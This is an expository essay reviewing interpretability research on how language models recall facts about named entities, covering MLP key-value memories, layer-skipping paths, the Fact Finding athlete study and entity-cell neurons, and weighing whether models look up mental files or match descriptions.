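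For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the list includes "Indonesia", "Jakarta", "government" and "Palace". It also includes "Thailand", "Bangkok" and "Buddhist", although Sukarno was a Muslim and governed from Jakarta. A single word can't be an error on its own, because its accuracy depends on how it is meant to relate to him. "Bangkok" would be false as his birthplace but could be true as a city he visited. The attributes rate would count it as a hit if any of the Wikipedia paragraphs mentioned it.

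Messier's list shows the same problem. It contains teams he played for (the Oilers, Rangers and Canucks) but also opponents (the Islanders and Leafs). Articles about a hockey player name his opponents as well as his teams, so a high attributes rate doesn't show that the model has stored who played for whom.

Both a file entry and a description need a predicate, such as "played for the Oilers". The method returns only single tokens, so the lists couldn't contain any predicates. They are compatible with a file, a description or a loose set of associations. The stray words may mean that some of what the model adds for Sukarno is also used for other Southeast Asian subjects. We would expect such sharing if the model matches descriptions, but a model that looks up a record by name could also retrieve contents that are shared or wrong.

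High scores could also come from words that would suit almost any subject. To control for this, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared how strongly the MLP outputs at a subject's name favour words connected with that subject and words connected with another subject (*The Intrusion Pathway*). In all five models they tested, the outputs favoured the subject's own words at the layer where the difference peaked. The advantage was smallest in GPT-2 XL, where it was gone by the final layer. A vector that held only a category, such as "hockey player", could also pass this test unless the two subjects were similar.

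Kukreja and colleagues found the same kind of enrichment at ordinary words. In "Computers are useful", the MLP outputs at "Computers" promote words connected with computers. But they detected no comparable enrichment with factual attributes at the first names in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store". Enrichment therefore seems to depend on whether the model has learned associations for an expression, not on whether the expression names a particular object. A mental file represents one object, so enrichment alone is not evidence that a model has such a file.

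The low scores in early layers are also hard to interpret. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, warn that converting middle layers directly into words can be unreliable. They therefore applied TunedLens, a version of the method that other researchers had already trained to correct for this, to random Wikipedia passages. Even so, more than 75 per cent of the top-ranked tokens at the first layer of one model, Pythia 6.9B, were among the ten most frequent tokens. Geva and colleagues excluded common words from their lists, so an early vector could carry a lot of information about a subject and still score close to zero. They accept that the conversion is only approximate, but point out that the rate continues to rise in the last few layers, where the conversion works better.

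A model can also describe what one of its early-layer vectors represents. *Patchscopes* used a prompt containing several names, each followed by a short description, with a placeholder at the end. The experiment replaced the placeholder's vector with one from the end of another name, and the model then wrote the missing description. For "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, the model wrote "Country in the United Kingdom" when given the vectors from layers 1 and 2. It described a title for female sovereigns at layer 4 and the title of the Prince of Wales's wife at layer 5. At layer 6 it described Diana herself, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles.

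These descriptions do have predicates, but the model's remaining layers process the vector after the researchers insert it, and those layers may add facts that the vector did not contain. The vector from layer 6 might hold Diana's biography, or only enough information to identify her.

### Minimal computation paths

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured how much a model must process a name before it can answer a particular question. They tested two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), on 2,000 queries each. In one example, the model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German".

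The first experiment looks for the layer after which the model could stop processing the name. It copies the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after a certain layer unchanged into all higher layers. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the higher layers to process the name any further. On average this first happens at layer 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, although a few facts take until layer 15 or even 20.

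Next they look for layers below this point that they can skip. They run the model on the same sentence with Bill Gates in place of Merkel, where the answer is "English", and save the vectors. In the Merkel sentence, they then feed the input vectors of her name straight into a higher layer, say layer 5. They fill the skipped layers with Gates's vectors so that attention heads at later words can't pick up anything about Merkel there. If the model answers "English", the jump was too long, and they try layer 4. If that works, they start from the output of layer 4 and again jump as far as they can.

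The layers where the jumps land make up a minimal path, meaning that the model can answer correctly when only these layers process Merkel's name, but not if any one of them is removed. If we count the input vectors as a step, the average path has 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen. Paths skip at least one layer in 33.1 per cent of cases in Llama and 78.6 per cent in Qwen.

Skipping layers is possible because each layer only adds to the residual stream. If layer 8 can use the output of layer 4, it doesn't need what layers 5 to 7 would have added. Those layers may still matter for other facts.

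Hochman and colleagues then let the search continue to the last layer, past the point where the model could already stop. Because the search always takes the longest jump that works, this tends to make it skip early layers and find routes through deeper ones. It found a different path for 80.1 per cent of the facts in Llama and 82.7 per cent in Qwen. These paths were longer, averaging 9.5 steps in Llama and 10.5 in Qwen, and ended around layers 14 and 18 respectively. In about a third of the queries, the early steps of one path could be joined to the late steps of the other.

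Some of these results depend on the method. When Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with Merkel's own most recent vectors instead of Gates's, the number of steps hardly changed, but the alternative paths ended about three or four layers deeper. They acknowledge that a model may never use these paths unless somebody intervenes. But their search doesn't try every combination of layers, so there could be many more paths than it found.

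They conclude that a model stores each fact across several layers. The paths show that the model needs several layers to produce an answer, but some of these layers may only prepare the name for a later layer that holds the fact, or convert the fact into a form that attention heads can use. A single layer could therefore store the fact, as Meng and colleagues conjectured. The alternative paths make this less likely, since they often bypass the layers that the model normally uses, but two layers could also each hold a copy of the fact.

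### One record or several

A model could assemble a subject's record over several layers and still be looking it up, as long as one identifier selects all the parts, so the number of layers doesn't show whether the model is doing a lookup. A hospital computer, for example, may keep blood types in one table and X-rays in another, and combine them when a receptionist asks for a patient's record. We would still call it one record, because the same patient number brings up every part.

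If the model has a file on Merkel, its contents often reach the rest of the sentence from several layers rather than one. Hochman and colleagues gave all higher layers the vectors from the end of the path and all lower layers Gates's vectors. Llama then failed on 44.5 per cent of the facts and Qwen on 56.1 per cent, because in those cases later words also needed vectors from earlier steps on the path. The final vectors were still essential. When Gates's vectors replaced them and everything above them, both models failed on more than 99 per cent of the facts.

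Hochman and colleagues tested whether a model works out who the subject is before it retrieves anything about her. Using the method from *Patchscopes*, they checked whether the model could write out her full name from a vector on the path. It could do so for only 12.9 per cent of the paths in Llama and 9.1 per cent in Qwen. This is some evidence against a separate identification step. But the model could still select a record using a key that doesn't spell out the name, like a patient number, and that this method can't detect.

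The paths also differ between relations. The models need fewer layers for some broad questions, such as which continent a place is on, than for more specific ones, such as where a company has its headquarters, but the order differs between the two models. If different attributes of the same person came from different layers, that would still fit file retrieval, with one record split across several tables. It would fit less well if those layers also responded to different cues, for example one to the person's name and another to her being a politician.

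Most of the queries also mention the relation before the subject. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", attention heads can copy information about the relation into the vectors at her name. They can't do this in "Beats Music is owned by", where the relation comes after the name. With the relation first, the model may therefore be computing an answer about Merkel's language rather than building a general record of her. Hochman and colleagues compared the two word orders and found no strong trend, except in where Llama's paths end, but they had few sentences that begin with the name. A better test would trace the paths for Merkel's birthplace and her mother tongue separately, in sentences that start with "Angela Merkel", to see whether the same layers supply both.

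## Whether the early layers look up a name or combine its parts

Whichever layers supply Merkel's birthplace and her mother tongue, something in them has to respond to her name. That could be a neuron's key. The view of MLP neurons as entries in a memory, each with a key and a value, comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* ("feed-forward layer" is another name for an MLP layer). They write the output of the layer as a sum with one term per neuron:

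MLP(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + …

Here x is the incoming vector, k₁ is the first neuron's key (the weights it applies to x), v₁ is its value, and f turns negative numbers into zero.

This is almost the formula for a key-value memory with softmax weights, except that its weights don't have to sum to one. One entry can therefore contribute strongly without reducing another's contribution, and the layer can add almost nothing if no key matches.

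### Michael Jordan in numbers

Suppose the vector at "Jordan" has one feature that is 1 when the previous token is "Michael" and another that is 1 when the current token is "Jordan". For "Michael Jordan", x is (1, 1). Take a neuron with the key (1, 1) and a threshold of 1.5. The threshold is the constant that *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes in the formula as a bias. The neuron's activation is

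f(1 × 1 + 1 × 1 − 1.5) = f(0.5) = 0.5

At "Michael" alone, or at the end of "Michael Smith", only one of the two features is present, so the sum is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which f turns into zero. If the value contains 2 units of "basketball" and 1 unit of "Chicago", the neuron adds 1 unit of "basketball" and 0.5 units of "Chicago" for Michael Jordan and nothing for Michael Smith. Without the threshold, it would add half as much "basketball" for Michael Smith as for Michael Jordan.

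This neuron fits file retrieval because its key contains only parts of a name and its value contains only attributes. Replacing "Chicago" with "Washington" in the value would therefore not affect when the neuron responds. If its key contained "plays basketball" and "Chicago" instead, the neuron would be matching a description.

An MLP layer can also recall facts by name without keeping anything like a file. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) constructed a layer that recalls every fact in a given set without error. Each neuron that supplies an answer has that answer's vector as its value. Its key is the sum of a subject's vector and the vectors of any relations that link the subject to that answer. These neurons square their input instead of applying f. When the input combines a subject and a relation, the neuron for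 the right answer matches both and contributes 2² = 4. Every wrong answer gets a total of only 2, from one neuron that matches the subject and another that matches the relation.

This layer stores "Jack was born in Boston" and "Jack worked at New York" in different neurons, and nothing retrieves them together. To retrieve a fact, the layer needs the subject and the relation in the same vector. It could therefore work at the end of "Beats Music is owned by", but not at the name, because the relation has not yet appeared.

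Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, also build facts directly into MLP layers, and they note that how trained models store facts is still unclear. Constructions like these prove that a layer could work as a lookup table, but training might produce something quite different.

### What keys respond to in a trained model

To find out what trained neurons detect, Geva, Schuster and colleagues sampled 10 neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they collected the 25 passages from the training data that activated it most and asked a graduate student to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron.

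Neurons in layers 1 to 9 mostly responded to the wording of a passage. One in the first layer, for example, responded to passages ending in "substitutes". Neurons in higher layers more often responded to topics, such as television shows. This fits the idea that early keys detect the tokens of a name, although the study sampled neurons at random and did not test for names.

Most of these neurons responded to more than one pattern, and the students found an average of 3.6 per neuron. A typical passage activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. When Geva, Schuster and colleagues converted each layer's output into a prediction of the next word, the layer's top word differed from every individual neuron's top word in at least 68 per cent of cases. A neuron that responds only to Michael Jordan would therefore be unusual, and establishing whether such entity cells exist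 requires separate evidence.

Researchers also cannot easily read the contents of an early entry. In layers 1 to 10, the word that a neuron's value favoured most almost never matched the next word in the passage that activated the neuron most. In higher layers, the two matched up to 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.0004 per cent by chance. The mismatch in early layers may arise because they write in a form that later layers still have to convert.

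### How a small model recalls an athlete's sport

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how a trained model gets from a name to a fact. They chose the narrow task of naming an athlete's sport, which could be baseball, basketball or American football. A first name or surname alone is usually weak evidence of the sport, so the model has to use the whole name.

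They used Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model they found that could do the task for many athletes. From a larger set, they kept 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 per cent. Some of these could be lucky guesses, since a model that assigned a high probability to one of the three sports at random would be right a third of the time. Each prompt began with the same example, about golf, to lead the model to name a sport without favouring any of the three.

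They then removed or simplified parts of the model while it could still do the task. In what remained, attention heads in the first two layers copy the first name to the position of the surname. MLP layers 2 to 6 process the result, and a simple linear classifier reads the sport from their output. For two-token names, the input to the MLP layers is just the sum of one vector for the first name and another for the surname. This reduced model still named the right sport for 86 per cent of the athletes in a filtered set.

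The five MLP layers contain about 50,000 neurons. In Nanda and colleagues' simplest hypothesis, many of these neurons work like the Michael Jordan neuron above. Each would detect a first name together with a surname and directly write everything the model has stored about that athlete. One neuron could do this for several athletes, but the neurons would all work independently of each other.

Cutting the connections between the five layers clearly damaged recall, especially when the connection started at layer 2. Under the hypothesis, this should have done little harm. The result alone does not rule the hypothesis out, though, because later neurons might depend only on some fixed change that layer 2 makes to every name.

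In a second test, Nanda and colleagues checked whether the same neurons contribute to every fact about an athlete, as they should if each neuron writes all the facts together. They found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall, then replaced the activation of one neuron at a time with its average and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer. The neurons that mattered for one fact mostly differed from those that mattered for another. The effects were moderately correlated only between the year he entered the NBA draft (1984) and the year of one of his Olympic appearances (1992), perhaps because both answers are years.

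This result counts against the idea that a single neuron gives access to all the stored facts about an entity, but the test covers only one athlete. The result is also compatible with separate neurons using a shared identifier to find separate facts.

The most direct test measured where the model combines the two parts of the name. A neuron's activation for Michael Jordan, minus its activations for Michael Smith and Keith Jordan, plus its activation for Keith Smith, is zero if the neuron only adds up contributions from the first name and the surname. For the neuron in the worked example, the result is 0.5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.5. Nanda and colleagues calculated a similar difference for the neurons that most directly affected the sport, before and after each neuron's threshold-like function. In the median case, that function produced only about 23 per cent of the difference. The rest was already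 in the neuron's input, so most of the combining had happened in earlier layers.

### Scrambling the name first

Nanda and colleagues' other hypothesis explains why a model would need several steps. A neuron that detects baseball or basketball players directly from the sum of two name vectors has a problem. Call its response to a name, before the threshold, r. Since r just adds a contribution from each part of the name,

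r(Michael Jordan) + r(Tim Duncan) = r(Michael Duncan) + r(Tim Jordan)

If both names on the left exceed the threshold, at least one name on the right must exceed it too. The neuron can't respond to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who both played basketball, without also responding to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan.

A model could avoid this by first hashing each name, which means scrambling it into a vector that has almost nothing in common with the vectors of other names, even names that share a part. Later neurons could then look up the scrambled names, with one neuron for all basketball players and another for everyone who played in Chicago. A scrambled name would work almost perfectly as a file number, because it would identify the athlete without describing him.

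The early MLP layers scramble names to some extent. Nanda and colleagues measured how far each layer's output departed from the equation above, and in most layers it went 60 to 70 per cent of the way to breaking the pattern completely. But a linear classifier that predicted the sport from a layer's output, trained on 80 per cent of the names and tested on the rest, improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a noticeable jump between layers 4 and 5. If the first layers only scrambled names, the sport would not be readable from their output. The MLP layers also produced larger outputs for names of known athletes than for unfamiliar combinations of the same first names and surnames, although pure scrambling should treat all names alike.

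Nanda and colleagues therefore rejected pure scrambling followed by lookup, but thought a mixed version might be partly true. In that version, the scrambled name would already contain some information about the entity, much as a patient number might begin with a code for the ward. The model would still look up the entity by name, but the record it retrieved would no longer be the only source of the entity's attributes.

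One neuron in layer 5 shows how looking up a name and combining its parts can mix. Given a random baseball player and a random other athlete, it is more active for the baseball player about 89 per cent of the time. Part of its input is information that the athlete plays baseball, which the neuron strengthens. When Nanda and colleagues removed the directions they had linked to that information, the figure fell only to 83 per cent, so the neuron probably also responds to other information about the names. It also responds to the word "External" in "External links" on Wikipedia, so it isn't purely a baseball detector.

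To match a description, a model would have to use some attributes to select different ones, for example using "plays baseball" and "plays in Boston" to find a particular athlete's date of birth. Strengthening "plays baseball" in response to "plays baseball" does much less than this. *Fact Finding* didn't test whether the early layers match descriptions.

### Why a pure lookup has no simpler steps

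After these results, Nanda and colleagues argued that the steps they were looking for might not exist. They distinguished features that describe a single example, such as being Michael Jordan, from features that many examples share, such as having the first name George. When a task follows a general rule, shared features help solve it. For example, an image classifier can detect edges and use them to recognise objects it has never seen.

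Memorising facts is different. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help anyone work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. If nothing shared by the names predicts the answer, a model gains nothing by computing shared features on the way to it. The steps in between can then only be arbitrary mixtures of individual names, such as

3 × (is LeBron James) + 1 × (is Aaron Judge) + …

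For a fixed set of names, one can describe any neuron by listing its activation for each name. Adding up these lists gives the output of the whole network. The result completely describes what the network does, but it only restates the lookup table.

The argument applies strictly only when there are no useful regularities, and the sports task has some. A classifier that sees only the last token of a name can guess the sport better than chance. Nanda and colleagues compare such cases to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but "children" has to be memorised. The regular part can be computed in meaningful steps, and only the exceptions require a pure lookup.

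The argument also limits what description matching can explain, because it has to begin with a lookup from the name to a first set of attributes. A model given only a name has no attributes to match at first, and apart from guesses based on the form of the name, it can get them only from stored associations. The two hypotheses differ about what happens next, when the available attributes could help select the rest.

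### How little the context matters

The early layers might also get attributes from the text before a name. To test this, Nanda and colleagues gave the model each athlete's name alone, without the golf example. Their classifier could still predict the sport from the early layers almost as accurately. The model apparently looks up an athlete's sport whenever the name appears, even when the text isn't about sport.

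Nanda and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in ordinary text. They cut passages down to their last five tokens and compared the vector at the final token with the one from the full passage. The two vectors were much more alike in early layers than in later ones, but they were not identical even in early layers. Fragments of words and names mean little until the model has joined them, which is plausibly why early layers deal with neighbouring tokens first and leave most of the wider context to later layers.

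This evidence is weaker than it seems on whether the model looks up a name or matches a description. The golf example was the same for every athlete and contained no information about any of them, so removing it could not take away a useful description. A better test would put a false description directly before the name, as in "the baseball pitcher Tim Duncan", and check whether the early layers still retrieve basketball.

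### Feature recall and feature combination

The Michael Jordan neuron first combines the two parts of his name and then retrieves facts about him. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) treats these as two general kinds of operation. In feature combination, a network builds one feature out of several others, as when an image classifier detects a circle by combining edges. In feature recall, one feature activates others that the network learned to associate with it during training. Beckmann thinks philosophers have focused on combination, which can't easily explain how a model writes a biography of Michael Jordan from a prompt containing little more than his name.

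Beckmann admits that the mathematics does not distinguish a lookup from a combination. Suppose a matrix of weights connects the features "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" to the features "basketball", "Chicago" and "San Antonio". If we start from the inputs, the matrix looks up "basketball" and "Chicago" for "Michael Jordan". If we start from the outputs, "basketball" combines "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan", since it responds to either. Every matrix product can be read both ways, and the numbers are always the same.

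One response is to accept that the distinction is only a useful way of describing networks. Beckmann also sketches a way to make it measurable, with a connectivity ratio for each output feature:

connectivity ratio = max|w| / sum|w|

The ratio is the largest weight leading into the feature divided by the total of all the weights leading into it, ignoring signs. For weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the ratio is 0.9. Nearly all the weight comes from one input, which suggests recall. For weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the ratio is 0.4, which suggests combination. This is close to the minimum, since the ratio can't fall below 1/3 with three inputs.

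Single neurons rarely correspond to single features, so researchers would first have to break the layer down into features, using methods related to sparse autoencoders. Beckmann leaves two tests for later work. The first would check whether high ratios appear where a model is recognisably retrieving an association. The second would check whether the ratios of many features fall into two separate groups, which would suggest a real boundary between recall and combination.

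The ratio has a problem even before anyone runs these tests. Suppose a layer is a perfect lookup table in which 500 players each have an equal connection to "basketball". The ratio for "basketball" is then 1/500, or 0.002, so plain recall would count as an extreme case of combination. Beckmann mentions a possible variant that would solve this by multiplying each weight by the current activation of its input. If only "Michael Jordan" is active, the other 499 connections contribute nothing and the ratio is 1.

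Even a good measure of recall would not show whether a model is looking up an entity or matching a description. A strong connection from "headphones" to "Beats Music" would count as recall, although it leads from an attribute to an entity. Evidence of combination would not distinguish the two either, since a network can combine parts of a name or parts of a description.

### Descriptions that mention the name

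A descriptivist could accept most of these findings and still argue that looking up a name is just matching a very short description. The Michael Jordan neuron detects the first name "Michael" and the surname "Jordan", which together seem to form the description "the bearer of the name 'Michael Jordan'".

The philosopher William Kneale proposed a version of this, taking "Socrates" to mean "the individual called 'Socrates'". Kripke objects that this is circular, like the repaired description of Gödel, because calling someone "Socrates" already means referring to him by that name.

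As in the Schmidt example, the circularity objection doesn't apply to a mechanism that only selects a record, because the neuron responds to the two tokens no matter who has the name. But it does apply to the claim that the record is about Jordan because the model stores it under his name, since that doesn't explain what makes the name his.

The descriptivist also misdescribes what the neuron detects. "The bearer of the name 'Michael Jordan'" describes a person, but the neuron responds to two words in a text. If a caption calls the wrong player "Michael Jordan", the neuron responds as usual, even though the man pictured doesn't have that name. The descriptivist can still call the key a description of the text, but in that sense a folder's label is a description too, so the reply no longer conflicts with file retrieval.

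Names shared by several people show the difference too. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* distinguishes a generic name, such as the "Alice" that all Alices share, from the specific name that each Alice has. A well-known computer scientist is also named Michael Jordan. The neuron in the example detects only the generic name, so it would add "basketball" and "Chicago" for the computer scientist too.

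A model could have a separate neuron for the computer scientist by adding a third feature to the key, one that is 1 when the text is about computing, and raising the threshold to 2.5. The neuron's activation would then be f(3 − 2.5) = 0.5 when the name appears in a text about computing and f(2 − 2.5) = 0 when it appears elsewhere. This key would combine a name with a description in the ordinary sense, and changing the topic while keeping the name would show that it does. Since little of the wider context seems to affect the early layers, a model may often distinguish the two men only in later layers.

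## Whether single neurons give access to single entities

The Michael Jordan neuron was an illustration, but researchers have looked for real neurons like it. Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain has "grandmother cells", single cells that respond to just one person. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for a counterpart in seven language models. They searched for entity cells, which are MLP neurons whose keys respond to one entity and whose values add information that fits it.

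An entity cell for Barack Obama would be a good candidate for the key to a file on him. It would be part of the weights, so it would persist between runs, and it would activate whenever his name came up, whatever the question.

Yona and colleagues chose 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of questions based on the public database Wikidata. These were 82 places, 48 people, 6 organisations and 64 other entities, many of them films. Their clearest results come from Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 28 layers.

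### Finding a candidate neuron

The search uses short phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". Yona and colleagues recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. Since the phrases mention different attributes of the same man, a neuron that responds equally to all of them is probably responding to his name and not to the attribute.

Some neurons are usually much more active than others, so Yona and colleagues first measured each neuron's mean activation μ and standard deviation σ on 399 general sentences. They then converted each activation a into z = (a − μ)/σ, which measures how unusual it is for that neuron. The stability score of a neuron for one entity is

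S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron with z values of 8 and 10 for two phrases has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 81. A neuron with values of 2 and 16 has the same mean, but its standard deviation is 7, so it scores only about 12. The neuron with the highest score in any layer becomes the candidate for that entity.

For 99 per cent of the entities, the candidate was in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions were the titles *Power* and *Saw*, with candidates in layers 22 and 27. Yona and colleagues point out that the search covered all 28 layers, so its range did not force this result, but the score does favour early layers. In those layers, the vector at a name depends less on the preceding words, as Nanda and colleagues found in Pythia, so a neuron will respond almost identically after "The origin of" and "The role of". That makes its standard deviation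 small and its score high. A later neuron could matter just as much for Trump but score lower because it also responds to the question.

Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, and they acknowledge this can make results for individual entities unstable. A neuron with z values of 3.00 and 3.02 scores about 906, far more than one with values of 8 and 10, although the first neuron responds much less strongly. Qwen2.5-7B has more than 500,000 MLP neurons, so some will have nearly equal values by chance.

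The score also doesn't compare the entity with other entities. A neuron that responded to every American politician could score highly for Trump. To show that a neuron is specific to one entity, researchers have to change its activation and see which answers this affects.

### Reversing a neuron's output

In the first test of this kind, Yona and colleagues multiplied the candidate neuron's activation by a number α between 1 and −3. The neuron adds nothing to the residual stream at α = 0, and subtracts three times what it would normally add at α = −3.

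The candidate for Obama is neuron 10,941 in layer 2. The recall score compares the model's answers about him with its answers when unfamiliar names replace his, and normal recall scores 1.0. At α = −3, recall about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996.

Trump is a useful comparison because he and Obama share many attributes. A neuron that represented "American president" should have affected both men. The result therefore fits an identifier better than a widely shared attribute, although a rarer attribute of Obama's could also produce it. Michelle Obama would be a harder comparison because her name ends in the same word.

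Across all 200 entities, 131 candidates passed this test, meaning that reversing them substantially reduced the model's recall about the entity without making the model break down. Candidates passed for 56 of the 82 places but only 26 of the 48 people.

Yona and colleagues conclude that these neurons are necessary for recall, but their test reverses a neuron's output, which does more than remove it. Suppose the Obama neuron adds 1 unit of a feature that later layers need, and other neurons add 3 units of the same feature. Without the Obama neuron, 3 of the 4 units remain, which may be enough. At α = −3, the Obama neuron contributes −3 units, which cancels the 3 units from the other neurons. The test shows that the neuron's output affects recall about Obama, but recall might still work without it.

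The result also seems to conflict with *Fact Finding*, where different facts about Michael Jordan mostly depended on different neurons, though Nanda and colleagues changed each neuron much less and used a different model. Yona and colleagues asked only two questions per entity, which is little evidence that one neuron supports every relation, as the key to a file should.

### Activating a neuron at a placeholder

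Yona and colleagues then tested whether activating a neuron could make the model answer questions about an entity that the text didn't name. They replaced the name with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and changed the model's activations at X in two steps. First they set the whole vector to the average vector for entities at that layer. Then they set the candidate neuron's activation to

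m + α(v − m)

Here m is the neuron's activation for the average entity and v is its activation for the real name. At α = 1 the neuron is as active as it would be for "Barack Obama", and at α = 200 its activation is 200 times as far from m. Yona and colleagues tried nine values of α from 1 to 200 and kept the best one for each entity.

They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. The model answered only 109 of 262 questions correctly even with the real name, so they used those 109 to judge the placeholder method. The right neuron produced a correct answer to 63.3 per cent of them. The average vector alone did so for 1.8 per cent, as did a neuron belonging to a different entity. Using several neurons instead of one only raised the number of entities that passed from 41 to 42 out of 79.

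Choosing the best α for each entity inflates the result compared with using a fixed value, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If each of nine attempts had an independent 1.8 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 15 per cent of the time, far below 63.3 per cent.

Because the experiment starts from an average entity vector, it doesn't show that the neuron could retrieve facts about Obama without one. The average vector presumably already carries the information that X is the name of something with a spouse, a birthplace or a director, so the neuron only has to supply what distinguishes Obama from other entities. Yona and colleagues describe the experiment as moving between entities rather than building one from nothing.

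This fits file retrieval, but the neuron's value could contain either an identifier or a bundle of attributes. If it contains an identifier, later layers use it to find "Michelle". If it contains attributes, "Michelle" may already be one of them, and a large α would amplify it. Researchers could test which is true by activating the neuron while holding the later MLP layers at X to their outputs for the average entity, much as Meng and colleagues did in their tracing experiment. If the model still answered "Michelle", the neuron's value probably already contained the name; otherwise, the later layers had probably supplied it.

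Yona and colleagues also tried to change a single fact about Obama. They trained a vector to add at the end of his name, in the layer containing the Obama neuron, so that the model would answer four prompts about his wife with a different name. The training also penalised changes to six other facts, including his birth in Hawaii and his vice president, Joe Biden. This resembles replacing one entry in a file, without changing the model's weights. However, the added vector can change any feature at that position, so the experiment doesn't show that the Obama neuron controls the entry. They also checked for side effects on the same six facts used in training, and tried the method on only one person.

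### An entity or a word

To find out what activates the neurons, Yona and colleagues repeated the search with different forms of a name. Most misspellings and other variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. "Paris" also led to a single neuron when written in several scripts, and "FBI" shared a neuron with its full form.

The FBI example is especially informative because the acronym and the full name share no words, so a neuron that responds to both can't depend on a single sequence of tokens. The neuron could give access to one file with two names, as with Cicero and Tully. Alternatively, both names might first activate attributes such as "American" and "police", which then activate the neuron. The neuron is in layer 2, where the model has done little processing, but even early layers can contain attributes, such as an athlete's sport in Pythia.

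The full list of candidates makes it less clear that the neurons track entities. Troy and Helen of Troy share a neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. In each pair, the longer name ends with the shorter one, and Yona and colleagues measured activations at the last token. So the neuron for Atlético seems to respond to the word "Madrid" or to the city, not specifically to the club.

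Mexico has a candidate neuron in layer 1 and New Mexico has a different one in layer 4. Both names end in "Mexico", so the neurons don't simply respond to the last word. The model may have learned "New Mexico" as a single expression, much like an ordinary word.

Many of the entities also have ordinary words as names. The films *Cars* and *Up* and the television series *Friends* each have a neuron that passed the reversal test. A prompt such as "The origin of Cars" doesn't make clear that it is about a film, so the neuron might respond to any mention of cars. One could check whether it is equally active in a sentence about parking.

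Yona and colleagues call the neurons a "latent entity vocabulary", and the comparison fits these examples well. A vocabulary can list "Madrid" and "New Mexico" without storing facts about either place, and it has one entry for a name even if several people share it. The tests so far may not clearly distinguish a neuron that represents a familiar expression from one that represents an entity.

The Madrid neuron can also have two roles. In text about the city, it helps identify the subject. In text about the club, it may add the attribute of being connected with Madrid. These roles would explain why Yona and colleagues found that reversing the neuron reduced recall about both the city and the club. Whether a neuron identifies the subject or adds an attribute can therefore depend on the subject.

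### How far the result generalises

The neurons mostly persist after further training. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, the search found the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 neurons passed the reversal test. Since this version started from the base model's weights, we would expect much of its structure to stay the same.

Separately trained models are a better test. In Qwen3-8B, the candidates were again mostly in early layers, but the effects were weaker. The comparison between Obama and Trump was noisy, so Yona and colleagues reported a cleaner one between London and Paris. This choice makes the example less convincing evidence about entities in general.

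Few entities outside the Qwen family passed both tests. In the table, an entity passes the injection test if activating up to five of its neurons raises the probability of the right answer to at least 30 per cent of what it is with the real name, and clearly above both controls.

| Model | Passed reversal, out of 200 | Also passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
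| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

OLMo-7B had the best results of the other model families, but reversing a neuron in it also reduced recall about the comparison entity. In these four models, different forms of a name led to the same neuron in only 30 to 50 per cent of attempts. The candidate neurons also tended to be spread over more layers and lie deeper in the network.

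Yona and colleagues suggest that the differences may come from the training data. They also note that their search could miss an entity that several neurons represent together. A model could still look up an entity through such a group, so the weak results for Llama and Mistral don't rule out lookup. But a single neuron per entity can't explain how language models recall facts in general. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, they found a neuron that passed both tests for only 74 of the 200 entities (37 per cent), and all of these entities were popular.

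### Whether mentions of one entity cluster together

If access to an entity can depend on many neurons together, their combined pattern may be easier to find in the whole vector at the entity's name. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) measured whether the vectors for different mentions of an entity lie close together and apart from those for other entities. They tested GPT-2, three Llama models and a Mistral model on about 160,000 sentences that mention almost 7,900 entities.

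They gave the model each sentence twice and took the vector at the end of the name in the second copy, so that it could reflect the whole sentence. They averaged the vectors for each entity to find its centre, then assigned each mention to the nearest centre. Suppose nine of the ten mentions of Georgia, the country, are nearest to its centre, along with three mentions of the American state. The country's group then has a purity of 0.75, because nine of its twelve vectors are mentions of the country, and an inverse purity of 0.9, because it contains nine of the country's ten mentions. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, about 0.82.

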